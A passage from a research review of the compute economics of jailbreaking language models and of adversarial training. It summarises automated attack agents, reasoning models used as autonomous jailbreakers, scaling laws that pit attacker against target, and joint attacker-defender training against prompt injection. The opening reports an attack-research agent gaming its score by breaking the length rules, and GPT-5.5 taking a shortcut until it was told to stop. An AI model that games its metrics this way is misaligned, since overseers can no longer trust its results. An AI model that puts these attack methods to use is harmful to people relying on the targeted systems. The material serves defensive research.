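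Such agents may only be able to use up what human researchers have already discovered. If so, progress should slow to the pace of new human ideas once the agents have tried the good combinations. One of the classifier runs is consistent with this. After about 95 versions, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for example by making its attacks longer than the rules allowed. Its practice score improved a lot, but the attacks did no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers had to tell it to stop. An attacker who automates this research still needs someone to check that the gains are real.

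The researchers reply that recombination was already enough to beat every published method they tested. They regard their results as a lower bound, because the agents could only test complete attacks and couldn't examine half-formed ideas as a person would. Ordinary tuning software did much worse than the agent. By its sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best result the software got from running 100 trials on each of 25 published methods.

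For a defender, I think the reply is the stronger argument, because a defense has to withstand the best attack anyone can assemble, even from old parts. Tests of a different kind of attacker support this. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) found that no single known attack tool worked on every AI agent tested, while a system that learned to combine the tools usually did better than any one of them. The objection matters more for forecasts. If progress comes mainly from recombination, one large drop in attack costs may be followed by much smaller ones. Nobody has yet run these agents long enough to find out.

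*Claudini* appeared in March 2026, and by July *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) had applied the same approach to commercial AI agents. The later paper criticizes earlier systems for recording which attacks worked but not the conditions that made them work, which leaves defenders with little idea of what to fix.

### AI models that do the attacking themselves

Using one AI model to persuade another to comply with harmful requests takes less preparation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer) a single set of written instructions and no further help. Each attacker held conversations of up to ten turns with nine target models, on 70 harmful requests.

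The reported success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a maximally harmful answer from at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target. Matching that rate would require access to all of the models and up to 360 messages per request. With all four attackers counted together, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to 2.86% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%.

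Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential for an attacker, because DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, had an average harm score of only 0.89 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1. Even if reasoning is necessary, it isn't sufficient. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and averaged only 0.55, partly because it kept describing its strategy in its messages to the target.

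They also argue that these attackers make jailbreaking far cheaper, since one model replaces a team of skilled people. That is plausible for labor costs. However, they didn't compare their attackers with earlier automated methods, so the experiment can't show how much the cost fell.

### The gap between attacker and target

General progress in AI could help either side if stronger models are better at both attacking and resisting attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues measured both effects in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would carry out attacks, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets in all. For each pair, they tried up to four kinds of attack on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request, and kept the best result.

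They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. To compare scores, they used the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. For a typical target, the fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

An attacker that scores 60% should succeed on 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 60%, 8% against one that scores 80%, and 2% against one that scores 90%.

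The formula depends only on the gap between attacker and target, so the success rate stays the same if both improve equally. But a deployed model doesn't improve. If it scores 80% and the best available attacker's score rises from 60% to 80%, the predicted success rate goes from 8% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest their deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

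Panfilov and colleagues used the same curve to forecast that human attackers will become steadily less effective as models overtake them, assuming that a skilled human would score 89.8%. This extrapolation is shaky because, near the top of the scale, a rise from 90% to 95% widens the gap as much as a rise from 60% to 76%, so a few faulty test questions could change the forecast greatly. Human attackers also learn, and can reuse a successful trick from one request on the next, which the simulated attackers didn't do.

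Developers can also make a model more robust than the curve predicts. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues left them out when they calculated the typical curve. Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of this robustness came with a loss of usefulness. But better attack methods shifted the curve in the attacker's favor and made it steeper.

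The most serious doubt is about attackers trained specifically for jailbreaking. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a general knowledge test may be a poor predictor of how well such models attack. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger models.

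More recently, OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, so the two presumably have similar general ability. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, they did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. OpenAI also compared them on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. With one attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants. It did better when it could test its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still.

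Panfilov and colleagues had noted that trained attackers often fail against newer targets. GPT-Red found attacks on models it hadn't trained against, but in the contest scenarios it succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Few outsiders could afford to train an attacker on that scale. Many more people could run the kind of search in *Claudini*, but only against a model whose internal numbers they can see.

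### What falling AI prices do to an attack budget

An attacker who never improves the method still gets more for the same money each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a level of performance, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

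Other measures of price decline give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 2.1-fold a year (0.73 log points). The cost per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens.

Suppose an attacker has $1,000, and each try costs $1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Today the money buys 1,000 tries. The table shows what it buys a year later.

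| Fall in price over the year | Tries for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 2.1-fold | 2,100 | 18.9% |
| 4.7-fold | 4,700 | 37.5% |
| 13-fold | 13,000 | 72.7% |

An attacker who always uses the cheapest model that can do the job is probably closer to the last row, and one who always buys the newest reasoning model closer to the first. But the whole bill often won't fall at the same rate, as the table assumes it will, because the attacker can switch to a cheaper attacker model but not to a cheaper target. Someone attacking a commercial model pays whatever its developer charges per query. A white-box attack on a particular open model needs the same number of FLOP every year, so it gets cheaper only as fast as computing does, and Roodman and Bye find that computing prices fall much more slowly.

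The table's figures also apply only if the target stays the same. On the capability-gap curve, the success rate of an attacker that scores 60% falls from 31% to 8% when the target's score rises from 60% to 80%. If every request were equally hard, the attacker could make up for this with about five times as many tries, and a 13-fold fall in price would more than pay for them. With a mix of easy and hard requests, the attacker would need more tries than that.

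Defenders buy from the same market. Suppose that both sides keep their budgets in dollars and that prices fall m-fold for both. The attacker can now afford m times as much compute. The defender can too, which multiplies the compute needed for a successful attack by m^s. The attacker's budget, measured against what an attack needs, therefore changes by a factor of

m^(1 − s)

The two effects cancel when the attack-defense slope s is 1. A 13-fold fall in prices leaves the attacker 3.6 times better off if s is 0.5 and 3.6 times worse off if s is 1.5.

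This holds only if the defender spends the savings. A developer that adversarially trains a model once and then leaves it in service doesn't benefit from later price falls, while attackers benefit fully. If s is 1 and the developer retrains once a year on the same budget, each retraining restores the balance, but by the end of the year attackers can buy 13 times as much compute to use against the old defense.

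## Attack compute against equal compute spent on adversarial training

How much either side gains from cheaper compute depends on the attack-defense slope s. Economists can derive such a slope from assumptions in models of contests, but measuring it requires an experiment that varies both sides' compute. Howe and colleagues ran the only such experiment on language models published so far. They trained models to resist attacks, saved copies during training, and worked out how much compute an attacker needed to break each copy.

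### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues experimented on two families of open models. They used ten Pythia research models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. These were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ in little except size. The researchers also used the newer and much more capable Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

They turned most of these models into classifiers by replacing the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 labeled examples of its task. The table shows the six tasks and the worst-case accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack.

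| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
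| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Even a tiny model can do most of these tasks, so the experiment could cover a thousandfold range of sizes. It's also easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier has worked. The seventh task was to respond to harmful questions, with GPT-4o judging whether the model had answered. Howe and colleagues used only the chat versions of Qwen2.5 for this task and didn't adversarially train them, so the measured slopes come entirely from classifiers.

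All three attacks add a short string to the text and leave the rest unchanged, so a spam email is still spam afterwards. The weakest tries random strings until one works. The strongest is the white-box gradient attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues also used. The third, called BEAST, is a black-box search that builds the string piece by piece and keeps the most promising versions. The gradient attack searches for a new string for every text, which makes it powerful, but the attacker has to run the full search each time.

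### How attack success rose with compute

Size alone did not reliably protect models. The gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Robustness rose steadily with size on the harmful questions, probably because the chat models had already had safety training.

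Attack compute had a much more regular effect. If P is the attack success rate and A is the attack compute, the results roughly follow

log(P / (1 − P)) = q × log A + c

The quantity P/(1 − P) is the odds of success, so this is a straight line on a graph of log-odds against log compute. The constant q is its steepness and c sets its height. Solving for P, with C = 10^c, gives

P = C × A^q / (1 + C × A^q)

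When success is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so P is approximately C × A^q. When success is common, the failure rate 1 − P is approximately 1/(C × A^q). Both are power laws. If q = 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds of success, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 2%, 50% to 67%, and 98% to 99%.

Repeated sampling can produce exactly this curve. In the mixed set of requests described earlier, where an attack with N tries per request leaves 9/(9 + N) of them unbroken, the odds of success are N/9, which is the formula above with q = 1. The gradient attack's tries aren't independent, because it improves its string as it goes, but a mix of easy and hard texts may help explain its curve too.

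When Howe and colleagues measured attack compute as a share of the compute used in pretraining (the model's initial training on text), q was usually smaller for larger models. There were exceptions, such as BEAST on the Spam task, where q rose with the size of the Pythia model.

### The training loop

Adversarial training starts with a finished classifier and an empty pool of attacked texts. Each round has four steps:

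1. Run the attack on 200 texts from the original training data, and add the attacked versions to the pool with their correct labels.
2. Put together 1,000 training examples, some from the pool and some from the 20,000 clean texts.
3. Train the classifier on those 1,000 examples.
4. Save a copy for testing, then begin the next round with a stronger attack.

The first round uses 200 attacked texts and 800 clean ones. By the fourth, the pool of attacked texts has grown to 800, and each round from then on uses 800 attacked texts and 200 clean ones. Later, the pool holds more texts than a round needs, so the software favors those that are recent or that the model gets badly wrong. Co-author Gleave (2024) explained in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that the clean texts are there because a model trained only on attacks would forget its original task.

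The gradient attack runs for 8 steps per text at the start of training and 64 at the end. Without this increase, it would hardly ever succeed in the later rounds, leaving the model little to learn from. To spend similar compute on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds, a model with a billion parameters for 8, and the largest for 5.

The defense uses compute both to train the model and to search for attacks, and most of it goes to the search. Each step of the gradient attack, with its 128 candidate strings and backward pass, takes about as much compute as 131 ordinary runs of the model. Searching on 200 texts for 8 steps each therefore takes as much compute as about 210,000 runs, while training on 1,000 examples takes as much as about 3,000. Not reprocessing the unchanged part of the text can save some compute, but the search would still take several times as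 much as the training, and far more by the last round.

### What the training achieved

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of the gradient attack from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved. In the Spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the pretraining compute succeeded half the time against Pythia before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. The protection also held when the test attack had 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training.

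Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and they used more FLOP overall. Howe and colleagues therefore describe larger models as more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the published data for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, registering his method before looking at the outcomes. For each model, he calculated the defense compute needed to hold the 128-step gradient attack to 10% success on the Spam task. This compute grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of training examples required fell as model size to the power −0.42. A model ten times as large therefore needed about 60% fewer examples but four times as much compute. On three other tasks, the estimated exponent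 for compute was between 0.35 and 0.49.

Which kind of efficiency matters depends on whether the defender is short of attacks or compute. If people write the attacks by hand, there may be only a few thousand, and a large model makes better use of them than a small one. If software can produce as many attacks as the defender will pay for, compute is the limit.

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the project, also found that larger models settled at a higher level of robustness when every model had 30 rounds of adversarial training. The larger models used far more compute in those rounds, so the result doesn't rule out small models catching up with equal compute.

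### The measured slope

The main result comes from a graph for Pythia on the Spam task, which plots the attack compute needed for 2% success on a single text against the compute used so far in adversarial training. The line for each model size has a slope below 1, so if a developer doubles the compute used for adversarial training, an attacker can keep the same success rate with less than double the attack compute.

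Howe and colleagues conclude that attack outpaced adversarial training in every model they studied. They show the slopes as lines on a graph without a numerical estimate for each, so this example uses an invented value to illustrate a slope below 1. Suppose s is 0.5 and the defender multiplies its compute by 16. The attacker then needs 16^0.5 = 4 times as much compute as before to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also multiplied compute by 16 would have four times the amount needed. On the attack curve above, with q = 1, this surplus raises the success rate from 2% to about 7.5%.

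The slope combines two rates. Suppose that the attacker's odds of success rise as A^q and that training lowers them as D^(−w), where D is the defense compute. The odds then stay the same as long as A^q grows in proportion to D^w, so that

s = w / q

A slope of 0.5 could mean that doubling attack compute doubles the odds, while halving them takes four times the defense compute. The defender can improve the slope with training that lowers the odds faster, which raises w. Anything that makes extra attack compute less productive also improves the slope, by lowering q.

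If training leaves q unchanged, the slope is the same at every success rate. If training also lowers q, the slope will be steeper at 50% success than at 2%, and the published graph will make the defender's position look worse than it is against an attacker who needs to succeed often. But a 2% success rate is enough for some attackers, such as a spammer who can send emails cheaply enough to tolerate having 98 out of 100 blocked.

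A success rate near 2% is also hard to measure precisely. Howe and colleagues tested each copy on 500 attacked texts, so 2% is about ten successes, and chance results on a few texts could noticeably move a point on the graph. The lines for film reviews, and for Qwen2.5 on two tasks, are a useful check on the Spam result.

### Why larger models might still favor the defender

Each line on the graph follows one model through its training. Developers also keep building larger models, and Howe and colleagues found that the lines for larger models tended to be higher and further left. They argue that if this pattern continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it, even though every line has a slope below 1.

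A defender with a growing budget can move from one line to the next. In this invented example, s is 0.5 for both models. When both have received the same amount of defense compute, the larger model takes eight times as much compute to attack.

| Model and training | Defense compute | Attack compute for 2% success |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 | 10 |
| Small model, more training | 1,600 | 40 |
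| Larger model, more training | 1,600 | 320 |

With the small model, using 16 times as much compute for defense raises the compute needed for an attack fourfold. If the defender also switches models, the attack compute rises 32-fold, which is a log-log slope of 1.25 across the two models.

Canale's figures allow a rough check of whether this happens in real data. A 128-step attack on a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much compute, because each step runs the larger model. Holding that attack to 10% success takes only about four times as much defense compute. As models get larger, attack compute therefore rises as roughly the 1.7 power of defense compute. The 95% interval for Canale's exponent puts this power between 1.3 and 2.4, so attack compute rises faster than defense compute across the whole interval.

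This number is uncertain. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. Canale thinks this probably overstated the compute needed to defend them, which would make large models look as if they need relatively little. The four smallest models all had the same training recipe, but their range of sizes is too narrow to settle the question. The compute needed may also rise faster with size among the larger models, although this result falls just short of statistical significance.

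The calculation also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. Adversarial training to Canale's target took about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest, so pretraining would make up nearly all of any total that included it. Every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute rises in proportion to model size, as attack compute does. With pretraining included, the slope across models is therefore about 1. If a developer trains larger models on proportionally more text, pretraining compute rises as the square of model size and the slope falls to 0.5.

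Developers mostly build larger models to make them more capable, so it's reasonable not to count pretraining compute as part of the defense. But Gleave argued in 2024 that larger models are both harder and more valuable to exploit, and that the two effects roughly cancel. The advantage of larger models may also be limited to attacks that need a lot of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that increasing a model's size raised the compute needed for the gradient attack much more than for a template attack.

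### Protection against attacks the model hadn't seen

The slope describes a defender who trains against the same method that the attacker will use. Real defenders have to guess. Howe and colleagues tested several ways of guessing wrong:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | Strong protection at every size |
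| Random, string at the end | Gradient, string at the end | Weak protection, better for small models |
| Gradient, string at the end | Gradient, string 90% of the way through | Good protection for large models, less for small ones |
| Gradient, string at the end | Gradient, string at the start | No reliable protection at any size |

Training against a strong attack protected models well against a weaker one, but training against a weak attack didn't protect them well against a stronger one. Training on random strings cut the gradient attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75% in small models and helped larger models less. In Canale's reanalysis, the gradient attack's success rate never fell to 10% against any model trained this way, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

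Earlier results suggested the opposite effect of model size. In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that training on random strings protected only the larger models against the gradient attack. They used a much weaker, 10-step version of that attack, which may explain the difference. If so, a defense that seems to protect against an attack it wasn't trained on may fail once the attacker uses more compute.

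The most worrying result is the failure when the attack string comes at the start of the text, because the attacker used the same method and changed only the string's position. The 2024 account suggests that large models may have learned something like "if the last ten tokens look odd, ignore them", which helps only when the string comes at the end. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed because it was expensive, but no model size did well.

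An attacker who knows several methods will use the one that needs the least compute. If a defender's training multiplies the compute needed for one attack by ten and leaves another unchanged, the compute needed to break the model rises only to what the unchanged attack needs. Further training of the same kind doesn't raise it any more, so the slope that matters to the defender is zero. Even in the less extreme case, with the string 90% of the way through the text, Howe and colleagues found slopes that were worse for the defender than in the main graph.

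Adding the new attack to the training set might fix the problem, but the defender then has to spend compute on another search. An attacker needs only one kind of attack that works, while defending against ten kinds could take up to ten times as much search compute as defending against one, depending on how much training against one kind protects against the others.

### The break-even number of attacks

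The main graph shows attack compute per text and defense compute per training run. To compare the total compute each side uses, we have to multiply the compute per attack by the number of attacks.

The break-even number is the number of attacks at which the two totals are equal:

n = D / A

If A = k × D^s, the break-even number becomes D^(1 − s)/k. When s is below 1, it rises as the defender trains more. The table uses invented figures with s = 0.5.

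| Total defense compute (FLOP) | Compute per attack (FLOP) | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^13 | 100,000 |
| 1.6 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^13 | 400,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1,600,000 |

In the first row, the defender has used 100,000 times as much compute as one attack takes. A million attacks would use ten times as much compute as the defender, and a thousand would use a hundredth as much. Each 16-fold increase in training compute quadruples the number of attacks needed to match the defender's total.

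An attack at this level of compute succeeds 2% of the time, so 100,000 attacks produce about 2,000 successes. That is 50 attacks per success, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP in the first row. An attacker who doesn't care which texts get through can lower that figure by choosing how much compute to use on each. On the attack curve above, if q is 1 or less, the attacker uses the least compute per success by making a small effort on many texts. If q is 2, the attacker does best by continuing until about half of the texts succeed. An attacker who needs one particular text to get through can't spread compute this way.

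We can estimate the break-even number for the experiment because the defender's search uses the same kind of steps as the attack. A model with a billion parameters trained for 8 rounds on 200 attacked texts per round, or 1,600 attacks averaging about 40 steps. That is 64,000 steps, the same as 500 attacks of 128 steps. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds, equivalent to about 3,400 such attacks, and the largest trained for 5, equivalent to a little over 300. Model size doesn't affect the comparison, since each step takes more compute on a bigger model for both sides.

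These numbers would be higher if the attacker needed fewer than 128 steps. With ten steps per attack, the break-even point for the billion-parameter model would be 6,400 attacks instead of 500. Either way, the defender uses hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as a single attack, which fits Gleave's remark that defense took "orders of magnitude" more compute. He saw this as a serious inefficiency but pointed out that leading AI companies have far more compute than he does.

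A busy email service could easily face thousands of attacks, so the compute it uses for this kind of training might be small compared with the attackers' total. That assumes each attacker has to compute a separate attack, which wouldn't be necessary if one string worked on most texts.

Gleave had also read the preliminary results as showing that doubling adversarial training could double the compute an attacker needs, a slope of 1. The paper published the following year found slopes below 1. With a slope of 1, the break-even number would stay the same however much the defender trained.

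### How far the result applies

The Pythia models were already weak by the standards of 2024, as Gleave admitted, and leading models are now far larger and more capable. The largest classifier that Howe and colleagues adversarially trained had 11.6 billion parameters, so predicting how a leading model would behave means extrapolating far beyond the data. The argument that defense eventually wins relies on this extrapolation. The slopes below 1 were measured, but they also might not stay below 1 in a much larger model.

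The tasks are also much simpler than refusing harmful requests. An attack on a classifier only has to switch its output from one label to the other, while a jailbreak has to produce a long reply that is useful to the attacker. But someone attacking a chat model can reword the whole request, put it inside a story or spread it over several messages, whereas these classifiers faced only an added string. It isn't clear which difference matters more. The result probably applies best to safeguard classifiers, which also sort text into acceptable and unacceptable.

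The strongest attack was white-box, meaning it used access to the model's internals, so the slope may differ for outsiders attacking a closed model. The measured slope is most relevant to open models and to developers testing their own models.

The training method may have made the defender's position look worse than necessary. Because the gradient attack grew from 8 steps to 64, the search in a late round used up to eight times as much compute as in the first. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that a method with a more efficient search could change the slope. If it only reduced the compute for every round by the same factor, it would move the line to the left and lower the break-even number without changing the slope. Researchers are still trying to reduce training compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a method that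 uses about 30% less compute per training step than an established alternative, but with some loss of robustness.

No one has published a replication on newer models. Canale reanalyzed the original data, which checks the analysis but not the experiment. His own training runs on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters dealt with other problems, such as false answers and flattery. Ehghaghi and colleagues used more recent models and counted attack compute carefully, but they didn't measure defense compute, so their results can't provide a slope relating the two.

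A replication would need copies of a recent chat model saved at several stages of adversarial training, a record of the compute used up to each stage, and attacks with large enough budgets to break every copy. It should also include attacks that the training hadn't covered. Few organizations outside the leading AI companies could afford this at full scale. OpenAI has used progressively stronger automated attackers to train each of its production models since GPT-5.2. Running one fixed attacker against all these models would give a rough version of the curve, although the models also differ in ways unrelated to adversarial training.

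## Other kinds of defensive training and how they fare against adaptive attacks

In Howe and colleagues' training loop, most of the defender's compute went to searching for attacks. With chat models, the search can take nearly all of it. Researchers have tried to improve on this either by avoiding the search through text or by training an attacker model that gets better at searching as the defender improves.

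### Why searching through text takes so much compute

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction does the most damage, but text can't be changed in such small steps. Casper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that gradient methods can't produce text attacks directly, because tokenization isn't differentiable. The white-box gradient attack therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to find the best one, so a single attack can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

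R2D2, an adversarial training method from the HarmBench researchers, reduces this by keeping a pool of attack strings and improving them gradually. One round of improvement still takes 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model on a text) and 5 backward passes (which work out how changes to the input would affect the output). In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted about 166 million passes in R2D2's full training run. That is about 320 passes per training example, of which only a few are needed to learn from the example.

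### Attacking the numbers inside the model

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers instead of the words. They add a small change, δ, to every embedding in a harmful request x, and improve it step by step:

δ ← δ + α × sign(gradient of log P(harmful reply | x + δ))

Here α is the step size, and a limit on the size of δ keeps the altered request close to the original. After ten steps, with δ still in place, they train the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. This method is called continuous adversarial training. Each attack takes 20 passes instead of 2,570.

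| | R2D2 | Continuous training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes to improve one attack | 2,570 | 20 |
| Training examples used | 512,000 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165.6 million | 0.55 million |
| Time per update on one A100 chip | 1,568 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The total is 299 times smaller for the continuous method, both because its search takes less computation and because it used 22 times fewer examples. At these speeds, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days on one chip, and the continuous method's 360 updates would take about 19 minutes.

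Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attacked the embeddings and four inner layers of Llama 2 7B at once. Their training took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. GPU hours are the better guide to what a developer would pay, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many a chip can run in parallel.

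An embedding with δ added doesn't correspond to any sentence a person could type. The method works only if a model that resists these impossible inputs also resists real text, and to a large extent it does. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B before and after latent training. The gradient attack's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the success rate of an attack that writes the opening words of the model's reply fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand. Xhonneux and colleagues ran their main tests on only 40 harmful requests, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they expect some new kinds of attack to get through.

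A saving like this lowers the break-even number of attacks, but it changes the attack-defense slope only if the saving varies with robustness. Neither study plotted attack compute against training compute, so neither gives a slope.

### Needless refusals

The easiest way to resist attacks is to refuse everything. Needless refusals use no extra compute, so they don't appear on a graph of attack and defense compute, but they make the product worse for honest users.

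Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely. Its training examples of harmful requests were mostly blunt commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands. This made it less safe as well as less useful, because polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. The problem had not shown up on standard knowledge tests because they usually leave out the chat formatting used in deployment, and the model refused much less without it.

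Reported refusal rates on harmless requests can differ widely for the same method. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests after latent training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used latent training as a comparison method. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5 7B.

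The two groups used different models and different test questions, and either difference could explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Even so, a model that refuses 99.6% of these harmless questions will score almost perfectly against jailbreaks, so an attack success rate means little without the same model's refusal rate for harmless questions.

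### Training an attacker and a defender together

Joint training updates the attacker and the defender together, because a defender trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks, and an attacker trained against a fixed defender may find one trick and repeat it. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well. The attacker scores when it breaks the defender and the defender scores when it resists, so when one improves, the other has something new to learn.

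In the system that Liu and colleagues built, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives one of 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful, and rewrites it to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender replies, and a separate judge model labels the request and the reply. The defender gains points for harmless replies and for refusing only when the request is harmful. The attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request, a rule that stops the defender from refusing everything.

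Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Suppose the judge scores each reply from −1 to 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the average score must be at least 0, because the defender could get 0 by always refusing. No prompt can score below that average, or the attacker would switch to it. Every reply is therefore safe, but only by the judge's standard, and real training may never reach the equilibrium.

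The table gives some results for Qwen2.5 14B. The middle column shows results for a defender trained on fixed attacks. The training data for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Refused harmless requests made to look suspicious | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
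| Refused harmless XSTest questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Joint training took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, because the model had to write new attacks during training. When practice on ordinary conversations was included, the total times were about equal. On Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with disguised harmful requests fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, but refusals of harmless requests that looked suspicious rose from 1.6% to 6.4%.

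Attackers that adapt during a conversation still often succeeded. Against the jointly trained Qwen2.5 14B, an attack that plans over several turns succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The success rate of a simpler rewriting attack fell by about half, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

The attacker's variety matters because the defender learns only from the attacks used in its training. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when they trained the two together. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also trained both sides, updating them in turn with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Their defenders became competitively safe and stayed useful, but their attackers lost variety over training. Training the defender as well evidently doesn't always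 prevent this. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained early versions of GPT-Red against one defender, and reduced it by using many defenders with different weaknesses.

### Joint training for AI agents

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to prompt injection. The defender is a 9-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks such as shopping and banking. The attacker plants text in what the defender reads, observes what the defender does next, and can revise later injections within the same task. Both sides train against current and past versions of each other so that the defender keeps its resistance to old attacks.

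In a final stage, the trained attackers target two stronger models. The defender then learns from 5,760 recorded runs, most of which show a stronger model resisting an attack and finishing the task.

| Defender | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.1% | 41.3% | 77.9% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 75.6% |
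| After joint training | 4.4% | 25.8% | 79.2% |
| After the final stage | 0.4% | 0.2% | 80.5% |

The final stage produced most of the improvement. Joint training still contributed, because attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time after that stage when the defender skipped joint training, and 9.0% when the recorded runs came from fixed attacks. A developer of the strongest model on the market would have no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it might not get the same gain.

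The 0.2% also comes from tests with the researchers' own trained attacker. On an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 adapted the injections, attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original model, 15.8% after joint training alone, and 14.1% after the final stage. The final stage helped much less against an unfamiliar attacker.

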